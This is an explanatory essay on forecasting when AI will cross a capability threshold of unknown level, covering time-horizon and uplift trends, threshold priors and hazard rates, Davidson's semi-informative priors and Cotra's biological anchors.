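# Forecasting when AI will cross a capability threshold whose level is unknown

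## The problem: a measured trend and an unknown threshold

Many forecasts of advanced AI begin with a measurable quantity that has been growing at a steady rate. The forecaster extends the trend to the level at which something important should happen, such as AI taking over all the programming at an AI company, and reads off the date. Nobody has observed that level, so the forecaster has to guess it, and the guess can move the date by years.

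*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) is a simple example of the method. It forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", roughly a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic tracked progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. From METR's data, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive when the horizon was long enough. Lifland's central guess for the required horizon was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

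At 2,000 working hours a year, a threshold of ten years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 quarter-hours. Growing from a quarter of an hour to that length takes just over 16 doublings, or about six years at 4.5 months per doubling. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is 250 hours, or 1,000 quarter-hours, which takes ten doublings, or not quite four years. The two forecasters start from the same measurements, but these estimates differ by more than two years because their thresholds differ. The full simulation lets growth speed up along the way, so its dates are earlier.

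Any forecast of this type needs three inputs: AI's current level, its rate of progress, and the threshold, which is the level at which the milestone arrives. The current level and the threshold must be measured on the same scale, here task length, so that the forecaster can calculate the gap between them and use the rate of progress to estimate the crossing date.

The same three inputs can be used with a different measure. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, did the same kind of calculation for uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of human engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. Daniel Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus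 one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028.

### Counting in doublings

Both sums count the distance in doublings because the quantities grow by multiplication. On an ordinary graph that ran up to ten years of work, everything under a few months would lie flat along the bottom. Forecasters therefore draw these trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications, such as from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100. A quantity with a constant doubling time (the time it takes to double) then appears as a straight line. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude and equals about 3.3 doublings. If a forecaster's threshold is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date is wrong by just one doubling time.

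Guesses about thresholds are often far off, so forecasters express their uncertainty as a range. Lifland's range for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, with a median of ten years. This is an 80% interval, meaning he gave a 10% chance that the true threshold is below one month of work and a 10% chance that it is above 1,200 years. The range is symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale, because ten years is 120 times one month and 1,200 years is 120 times ten years. The distribution is lognormal, which means it forms a bell curve when drawn on a logarithmic axis.

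### Why the threshold is a different kind of number

Researchers can measure AI's current capability and how fast it is improving, and others can check their work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is a little over one doubling, or about five months at Lifland and Jurkovic's rate. Lifland's interval for the threshold is much wider, covering a factor of 14,400, which is nearly 14 doublings and more than five years.

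The measured inputs are also uncertain. A doubling time describes past progress, and future progress may be faster or slower. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Even present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between, among other things, a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure.

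No study of today's models, however good, can show directly what level of uplift or task length is enough, because no system at that level exists to examine. Forecasters instead use a threshold prior, which is the probability distribution they hold over possible thresholds before seeing a piece of evidence. The revised distribution afterwards is called the posterior. The most direct evidence about a threshold comes when AI reaches some level and the milestone doesn't arrive. If the time horizon passed one month and no superhuman coder appeared, Lifland would have to take the 10% probability he had placed below one month and spread it proportionally over the higher levels, making each a ninth more likely. Such evidence gradually rules out low thresholds but doesn't show how high the true threshold is.

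Even when a threshold's level is written down, informed people may disagree at the time about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy names a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible cause. Early in November 2026 Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public evidence that the company had already met it. That evidence came from METR, which had studied Anthropic with inside access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations.

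Safety planning depends on when AI will cross the threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capability that calls for them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most mental work.) The researchers would time this preparation by forecasts of when AI will reach a dangerous threshold, so if a forecaster sets the threshold too high, the safeguards will be late.

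### Three sources of doubt

A forecaster can be unsure about a threshold because the milestone has no exact definition. AGI is the standard example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts. One common version is AI that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Two people may agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it qualifies, and they would need a stricter definition rather than more data to settle the question.

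A strict definition can still leave the required level on the yardstick unknown. Lifland and Jurkovic define the superhuman coder with numbers, but their estimates of the time horizon it requires differ by a factor of 80. Part of the difficulty is that METR's test tasks are tidier than an engineer's real work. Lifland estimates that the requirement is only about six months on real tasks, timed against the best people with strong incentives, and he raises this to ten years to allow for the gap between such work and METR's tests. Kokotajlo expressed the same doubt in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025): "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?"

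There may also be no level on the chosen measure that is high enough. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear whether "any finite value" of time horizon corresponds to the full automation of coding, partly because of what time horizon means. On a natural reading, an AI has a time horizon of one year if a company does better to use the AI for tasks much shorter than a year and to hire a person for tasks much longer. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length then has no finite time horizon, whereas a trend that keeps doubling at a constant rate always stays finite. Kokotajlo argues that the trend must at some point become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, until the time horizon becomes infinite.

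A simpler reason is that the time horizon may not measure something the milestone requires. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward it. If automating research also takes judgement that can't be checked automatically, a time horizon based mostly on checkable tasks could rise a long way without models reaching the milestone.

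Computation, the measure used in several well-known forecasts, has a similar weakness. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training computation is the total number of these operations used to train it. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If new methods make training twice as efficient, the same training computation yields twice the effective compute. But to establish that one method is twice as efficient as another, a researcher has to show that it reaches the same level of capability with half the operations, which requires a separate measure of capability. Sarma and colleagues add that the amount of computation does not uniquely determine what a system can do.

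A forecaster who takes this last doubt seriously should either reserve some probability for the possibility that no level of the measure marks the threshold, or switch to another measure. The AI Futures Project switched in August 2026, giving uplift more weight than time horizon, partly because its members were more confident about how much uplift full coding automation would require.

### Four milestones

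Transformative AI is the broadest milestone that forecasters use. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Later forecasters have often defined it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

The other three concern work inside a single AI company. Lifland and Jurkovic's superhuman coder exists when the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer it has, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing them. The Automated Coder is a weaker condition that doesn't require the thirtyfold speed-up. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it arrives when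 a company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering.

The Superhuman AI Researcher extends this choice to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system must be able to do all the coding and also have what forecasters call research taste, the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

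Forecast dates for different milestones are not directly comparable. Transformative AI depends on how quickly the rest of the economy takes up the technology, whereas an Automated Coder could exist inside one company before anybody outside knew of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Even milestones that sound almost equivalent can produce very different dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

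The same name can refer to different milestones. In early 2025, a Superhuman AI Researcher had to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the best human researchers. By December of that year, the AI Futures Project required only that it match them. The group's forecasts also now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down.

When a forecast was made also matters. In the first-quarter update of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was the middle of 2028. In November he and his colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, which by their definition must already be an Automated Coder, at some point in 2027. The harder milestone has the earlier date because the group had brought its forecasts forward in between, chiefly in response to METR's study of Anthropic.

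## How doubt about the threshold becomes doubt about the date

A forecast of this type divides a distance by a speed. Let x stand for AI's present level on a logarithmic yardstick (the measure on which the forecaster places both today's AI and the threshold), g for the amount the level rises each year, and θ, the Greek letter theta, for the threshold. After t years at a constant rate the level is x + gt, and AI reaches the threshold when x + gt equals θ. Solving for t gives the time to crossing, T:

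T = (θ − x) / g

If the distance θ − x is in doublings, g is in doublings a year, as in the sums for Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds.

A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold θ is therefore unsure of the crossing time T. If the growth rate g is known, the distribution of T has the same shape as the distribution of θ, but on a different scale. The median time is the median distance to the threshold divided by g, and the spread in years is the spread in θ divided by g.

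A hypothetical forecaster thinks the threshold lies about four orders of magnitude above today's level, and she expresses her doubt as a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Her yardstick rises by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly triples. T then has a mean and median of 8 years and a standard deviation of 4. Her 80% interval for the crossing, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 2.9 to 13.1 years.

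That range is fairly narrow for somebody who knows so little about the threshold. On the original scale, her 80% interval for θ runs from 27 times today's level to 3.7 million times. Because growth is rapid, the yardstick would cover this factor of more than 100,000 in about ten years. If the yardstick rose by one order of magnitude a year, the same uncertainty about θ would give an interval of 1.4 to 6.6 years, and at a quarter of an order of magnitude a year it would give 5.7 to 26.3 years.

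### When the growth rate matters more

Real forecasters are unsure of g as well. The delta method is a standard approximation for carrying errors through a formula: multiply the error in each input by the rate at which the answer changes with that input, then add the squares. Write D for the distance θ − x and σ for a standard deviation. T changes by 1/g for each unit of distance and by −D/g² for each unit of growth. If the errors in D and g are independent, then

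σ(T)² ≈ σ(D)²/g² + D²σ(g)²/g⁴

and dividing through by T², which is D²/g², leaves

(σ(T)/T)² ≈ (σ(D)/D)² + (σ(g)/g)²

So the input with the larger percentage error contributes more to the uncertainty in T. In the example, the distance is 4 give or take 2, an error of 50%. If the growth rate is 0.5 give or take 0.1, an error of 20%, including that error raises the standard deviation of T only from 4 years to 4.3. The growth rate would have to be uncertain by 0.25 to contribute as much as the threshold.

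Uncertainty about the growth rate matters more when the threshold is further away, because an error in the rate accumulates for as long as the trend runs. If the threshold were ten orders of magnitude away, still give or take two, the distance would be uncertain by 20% and the two errors would affect the date equally. Beyond that distance, learning more about the growth rate would narrow the forecast more than learning more about the threshold.

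An error in the present level adds to the error in the distance to the threshold, but it's usually small. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for METR's time horizons is 0.36 of an order of magnitude. If we treat that as a standard deviation and combine it with the 2 orders of magnitude in the example, the total is 2.03 orders of magnitude.

The delta method approximates every relationship as a straight line, but the one between T and g is curved. In the example, the crossing comes after 13.3 years at g = 0.3 and after 5.7 years at g = 0.7. An error of 0.2 in g therefore delays the date by 5.3 years if growth is slower than estimated but advances it by only 2.3 years if growth is faster, so uncertainty about growth mostly extends the late end of the forecast.

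If growth is partly random, even a forecaster who knew the threshold and the average growth rate exactly might be unable to name the date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyzes a model of runaway growth in which progress comes in steps of random duration, each taking on average q times as long as the one before, with q less than 1. As the event approaches, the uncertainty shrinks in years, but the standard deviation of the remaining time stays the same fraction of its mean, √((1 − q)/(1 + q)), which is 58% when q is 1/2. The result holds only for that class of models, and the steady trend in the example has no such randomness.

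### What a forecaster learns when nothing happens

Suppose four years pass and the yardstick rises by two orders of magnitude, as the forecaster expected, but the milestone hasn't arrived. She can now rule out every threshold below the level AI has reached. Those thresholds had 16% of her original probability, so she sets their probability to zero and scales up the other 84% until it sums to one.

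Her new median is the date that splits the remaining 84% of the probability in half. A bell curve with mean 8 and standard deviation 4 has 42% of its area above 8.8, so the median crossing date moves from year 8 to year 8.8. The 80% interval becomes year 5.2 to year 13.5. Four years have already passed, so her median remaining wait is 4.8 years.

The chance of a crossing in the near future has meanwhile gone up. The hazard rate measures this as the chance per year of crossing now, given that AI has not already crossed. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), which covers forecasting models for data of any kind, defines the hazard period by period. If the hazards in successive periods are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability of no crossing after k periods, called the survival function, is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ). In continuous time, the hazard at a given date is the height of the original distribution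 at that date divided by the probability that AI has not crossed by then.

The forecaster's hazard starts at 1.4% a year. At year 4 her bell curve has a height of about 6% a year, and dividing by the 84% of the probability that remains gives a hazard of 7.2%. At year 8 the height is 10% and half of the probability remains, so the hazard is 20%. By year 12 it is 38%. After four years without a crossing, her median date is later, but a crossing in the next twelve months is five times as likely as it was at the start. This matters to anyone deciding when safeguards must be ready.

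Strictly, she should already have ruled out thresholds below today's level on the first day, because she knew that the milestone hadn't arrived. Her bell curve gives those thresholds 2.3% of its probability, and removing them moves the initial median from 8 years to 8.1.

All of this assumes that she would notice a crossing at once. If an AI company could pass the threshold a year before anyone outside the company knew, four years without a known crossing would rule out only the thresholds that AI had reached by year 3.

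### Why the tail of the prior decides the hazard

The rising hazard comes from the shape of the threshold prior, particularly its tail, which covers very high thresholds. When the survival function is plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, the hazard is the steepness of the curve's descent. Under a thin-tailed prior such as the normal, the curve bends downwards and the hazard rises. The curve is a straight line under an exponential prior, so the hazard is constant, and it flattens out under a heavy-tailed prior, so the hazard falls.

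The table compares four priors. Each has a median distance of four orders of magnitude, which initially puts the median date at year 8. The log-uniform prior spreads probability evenly between zero and eight orders of magnitude. The Pareto prior is a power law shifted to start at zero, and it gives an 8/(8 + t) chance of no crossing within t years.

| Prior over the distance | Hazard at year 0 | Hazard at year 4 | Hazard at year 8 | Median date, seen from year 4 | Median date, seen from year 8 |
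|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4% | 7.2% | 20% | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| Log-uniform | 6.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 10 | 12 |
| Exponential | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12 | 16 |
| Pareto | 12.5% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 16 | 24 |

At year 4 the four hazards are almost the same, so four forecasters with these priors would offer similar odds on a crossing in the next year. But one would put the median less than five years away, and another would put it twelve years away. Under the exponential prior, the median remaining wait is always eight years, however long the forecaster has already waited. Under the Pareto prior, it grows by a year for each year that passes. *Statistical Inference for inter-arrival times of extreme events in bursty time series* (2018) describes the same behaviour for recurring crossings: the longer it has been since the last extreme event, the longer the expected wait for the next one.

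Whether a distribution has a heavy tail depends on the scale. Lifland's lognormal prior over the required time horizon has a long tail in hours but not on a logarithmic scale, so with a constant doubling time it produces a rising hazard. A power law over raw computation becomes an exponential distribution on a logarithmic scale, because each further order of magnitude has the same chance of containing the threshold if no lower one does. The hazard is then constant if computation grows exponentially at a steady rate. To get the falling hazard in the last row of the table, a forecaster needs a power law over the number of orders of magnitude.

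The choice among these shapes depends partly on what the forecaster thinks she knows. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) rejects the normal distribution for the total time that AGI will take. He argues that if researchers had tried and failed for 500 years, each further year of failure should not make anyone more confident of success. A forecaster who can measure AI's capability has a better reason for a rising hazard, since she can watch AI climb through the range where she expected the threshold. But by year 16, the forecaster in the example would have ruled out levels that held nearly 98% of her prior probability and would put the hazard at 59% a year. It would be more sensible by then to conclude that the prior was wrong.

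A log-uniform prior requires an upper end, a level by which the milestone will almost certainly have arrived. If the forecaster has such a level in mind, a heavy-tailed prior expresses that belief poorly. Davidson gives the example of someone who is sure that AGI takes more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it takes less than 10⁴⁰. A heavy-tailed prior fitted to those beliefs puts more than half of its probability below 10²³, because its tail is so long that it can leave only 10% beyond 10⁴⁰ by concentrating most of the rest near 10²⁰. Spreading the 90% evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude instead puts the median near 10³¹. But if the upper end is arbitrary, the hazard is too, because it rises sharply as the trend approaches that end.

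### If no level is high enough

The forecaster may also doubt that any finite level on her yardstick is enough for the milestone. If she gives a 20% probability to there being no such level and keeps the bell curve for the other 80%, her initial median forecast is 9.3 years instead of 8.

Each year without a crossing eliminates some of the probability in the bell curve but none of the 20% on "never", so the probability of "never" grows after rescaling. It reaches 23% at year 4 and 33% at year 8, and passes one half at about year 10.7, after which she has no median date. The hazard is 5.5% at year 4 and 13% at year 8, peaks at about 16% between years 10 and 11, and falls to 5% by year 16. A modest doubt about the yardstick therefore stops the hazard from rising indefinitely, even when the rest of the prior is thin-tailed.

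"Never" means only that progress on this yardstick never brings the milestone. The milestone may still arrive through something the yardstick doesn't measure, so the forecaster should use a different forecast for that 20% rather than treat it as the chance that the milestone never arrives.

### Counting failures instead of measuring progress

In his report, Davidson considers how to forecast AGI without any measure of AI's progress. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field of AI. Each year, this person learns only what resources are going into AI research and that AGI doesn't exist yet. By AGI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

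The oldest answer is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is 20%.

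Davidson finds this far too high because of the probability the rule starts from. A person using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If each month is a trial instead of each year, the ten-year probability rises to 99%.

His remedy is to keep the unknown p and begin with more weight on small values. In the simplest version, p has the density b(1 − p)^(b − 1), which statisticians call a Beta(1, b) distribution. Setting b = 1 recovers Laplace. For a known p, the chance of m failures in a row is (1 − p)^m. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

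∫ b(1 − p)^(b − 1) (1 − p)^m dp = b/(b + m), with p running from 0 to 1

The chance that the first trial succeeds is therefore 1/(b + 1). Observing n failures multiplies the density by (1 − p)^n, which gives a distribution of the same family with b + n in place of b. So after n failures, the chance that the next m trials all fail is (b + n)/(b + n + m). With a first-trial probability of 1/300, b is 299. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of 16 more is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

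This is the Pareto prior from the table, with b = 299 instead of 8. As of 1956, half of the probability lies beyond 299 years of effort, about 11% beyond 2,500 years and 3% beyond 10,000. Davidson points out that one can ignore the trials and treat the formula as a distribution over the total effort AGI requires. That makes it a threshold prior over years of research, or over whatever other measure of effort the forecaster uses.

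The hazard falls even though every trial has the same chance of success, because the forecaster doesn't know that chance and each failure makes the higher values less credible. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a paper on how AI agents fail partway through a task, includes a short general proof. A constant hazard gives a straight line on the logarithmic survival graph. On the same graph, an average of such survival functions is either straight or bends upwards, so the average hazard never rises.

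Another input, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how quickly the forecaster learns from failure. The formula above uses one virtual success, so if the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the annual chance to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the same failures lower it only to 1/110, and as the number grows, the annual chance approaches a constant 1/100. Davidson prefers values between a half and one.

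### Davidson's inputs and results

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson sets it by comparison with other technologies and problems:

- Eleven ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build took a median of 75 years. From these he derives a lower bound of 1/3000, a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- Scientists are trying to build many other transformative technologies today. If each had a high annual chance, implausibly many would arrive in the next decade, which suggests a ceiling of about 1/100.
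- Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare in history, which suggests a ceiling of 1/130.
- Mathematicians settle a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1/170 a year. The data here are the best of the four, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. Counted in calendar years, that range implies a 1.5% to 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability for 1/300 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

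Counting something other than years changes the forecast more. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have spent on AI. He calibrates this so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, gets the same forecast as when each year is a trial. His preferred estimate of AI's growth was about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains about two and a half times the usual number of trials. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 then count as 40 trials and the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 count as 200, which gives a probability of 40/(299 + 200), or 8%. When a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, which he expected to grow faster still, his central figure is 15%.

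His overall estimate initially gives each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. The result is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (1% to 18% with other inputs he finds plausible) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies AI trends, gives a probability of about 11% by 2050.

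Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible has the same effect as allowing for "never" in the invented example, and it can reverse the order of two forecasts. A person who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 gives AGI by 2036 an 18% chance, while a person who starts at 1/100 gives it 8.9%. If both had also started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure would have raised that probability to 67% for the first person and 29% for the second. Their forecasts for 2036 would then be 5.9% and 6.3%, respectively.

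Davidson argues that decades of failed attempts are weak grounds for thinking AGI must be far off, because in his framework the failures mainly count against very optimistic priors. Somebody who started with a 1/1000 chance of AGI per year would lower it only to 1/1064 after 64 years of failure. A very low forecast for 2036 therefore mostly reflects what that person believed before AI research began.

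### The evidence the framework leaves out

In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, a reader calls the prior useless, arguing that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and can have no sensible probability. Davidson's method partly avoids this problem because he checks the first-trial probability against a longer stretch, for example a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of effort. Once that figure is fixed, it hardly matters whether a trial is a year or a month. The forecaster must still choose the 25%, and most of the guesswork is in that choice.

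Another reader, replying to Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, suspected double counting. People know that AGI is highly ambitious because decades of work have failed to produce it, so a low first-trial probability may already reflect those failures, and applying the rule would count them again. Davidson answered that it would have been fair to call AGI highly ambitious even in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. He conceded that knowing about the later failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative.

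A more serious problem is that the framework leaves out all visible progress. The person in isolation learns how many researchers there are and how much computation they use, but nothing about what their systems can do. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year rule counts 70 failures, including the six years since 2020, however much AI improved in those years. The chance for the following ten years is then 10/379, or 2.6%.

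Davidson lists the omission among the framework's weaknesses, but says he meant the framework as a starting point, to which a forecaster should add other evidence. In 2021 he thought AI was visibly far from AGI, which made AGI less likely in the next few years. Ruling it out before the end of 2025 would lower his 8% to 4.6%. He also thought surveys of experts and Cotra's estimates of the computation required supported higher probabilities over the following decades. If people can measure what fraction of the way they have come and how fast they are moving, he says they should extrapolate instead of using the framework, as engineers did with the number of transistors on a chip.

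The reply is fair, but it means the framework adds little once a forecaster trusts a measure of progress. A prior that starts from a fraction of a percent a year can't by itself produce a forecast like the AI Futures Project's, which expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That forecast is based on measured progress, and a person who distrusts the measurements, or doubts that they bear on the milestone, will end up closer to Davidson's numbers.

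### An unknown number of missing breakthroughs

A middle course between counting failures and measuring a distance is to treat the milestone as a set of separate achievements, an unknown number of which are still missing. Davidson tried two versions, in which several independent tasks must all be completed, either in any order or one after another. AGI then has almost no chance of arriving in the first years, because there isn't time to finish everything. The chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, climbs for a few decades and then declines slowly, as continued failure suggests that the remaining tasks are hard.

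The more realistic assumption that AGI requires many tasks changes his forecast less than one might expect. With the chance of AGI within the first hundred years fixed at 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because the models with more tasks move probability from the early decades to later ones. These models include only the information that at least one task is unfinished, so the forecaster can't rule out that only one remains.

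The number of remaining tasks makes a much larger difference. If Laplace's rule is applied to each task separately, the chance of finishing them all by 2036 is 20% if one task remains unfinished after 64 years, 4% if two do, and 0.8% if three do. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the tasks are independent. Under that assumption, even if researchers had completed 997 of a thousand tasks, their success would not raise the estimated chance of completing the last three.

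Davidson suggested treating the number of tasks as uncertain but didn't build such a model. Maresca (2025) builds one in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a study of how expectations about AI might affect interest rates. In his model, transformative AI arrives after n technical breakthroughs, where n is random between a minimum and a maximum. Each month is a trial that may bring one breakthrough, and the chance of success follows a beta distribution, as in Davidson's rule. He tunes the inputs separately to match forecasts from Cotra and from the forecasting site Metaculus, and assigns any probability beyond 60 years to "never".

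The households in Maresca's model update their forecasts once a year, based only on the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Maresca calls this passive learning. He leaves to later work a version in which households also update on how many breakthroughs they have seen.

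## Biological anchors: a prior over the computation required

Maresca tuned one version of his model to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate the threshold itself, which she measured as the computation needed to train a transformative AI model, and when an AI project could afford that much. She used "transformative model" to mean a single trained system that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running.

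Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used biology to estimate the threshold. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and scientists can roughly estimate how much it computes and how much all animal brains have computed since the first neurons. She combined six such comparisons, the "biological anchors", into a threshold prior over training computation. The anchors' medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

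### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because the model designs of 2020 still seemed crude.

She counted this per "subjective second", the time it takes a model to process as much as a person does in one second. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, people read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person uses a thousand times as much computation per clock second as it would at human speed, but the same amount per subjective second.

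Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Neural networks typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she thought that a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. It would therefore perform 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She expected researchers to keep the number of parameters down, because models with fewer parameters need less training data, and settled on 3 × 10¹⁴. This is slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

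The amount of training data depends on what she called the effective horizon length: how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. In predicting the next word of a text, the answer comes almost at once. In running a research project, it might take months. Each stretch of experience of this length counts as one data point, and larger models need more data points. Cotra multiplied these quantities together:

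training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points, where K and α describe how data requirements have grown with model size.

She tried the formula on a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that its size would be between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with an F of 10¹¹ and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, and that the horizon would be an hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training takes about 65 billion data points and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

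Cotra's transformative model is 100,000 times as large, which multiplies F by 100,000 and the number of data points by 10,000. With a horizon of one hour, it would need about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Her own medians, which come from simulations that give every input a distribution, are somewhat lower than estimates from these single values.

### One second or several years

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

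Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning method by hand, so she thought they would have to train a model until it developed one, a process called meta-learning. Evolution produced human learning by selecting among animals over whole generations, and telling which of two models learns better might likewise take months or years of experience.

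People can also shorten the horizon by rewarding a model for actions they expect to turn out well, without waiting for the result. They can break long reasoning into short steps and train the model on each one, or train it on short tasks and hope the skills carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although Cotra puts the length of a game at about twenty.

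A transformative model would probably learn different skills over different timescales, and the average timescale, or effective horizon, depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that play out over one second, the same share of the remainder goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. An 80% share gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much training computation.

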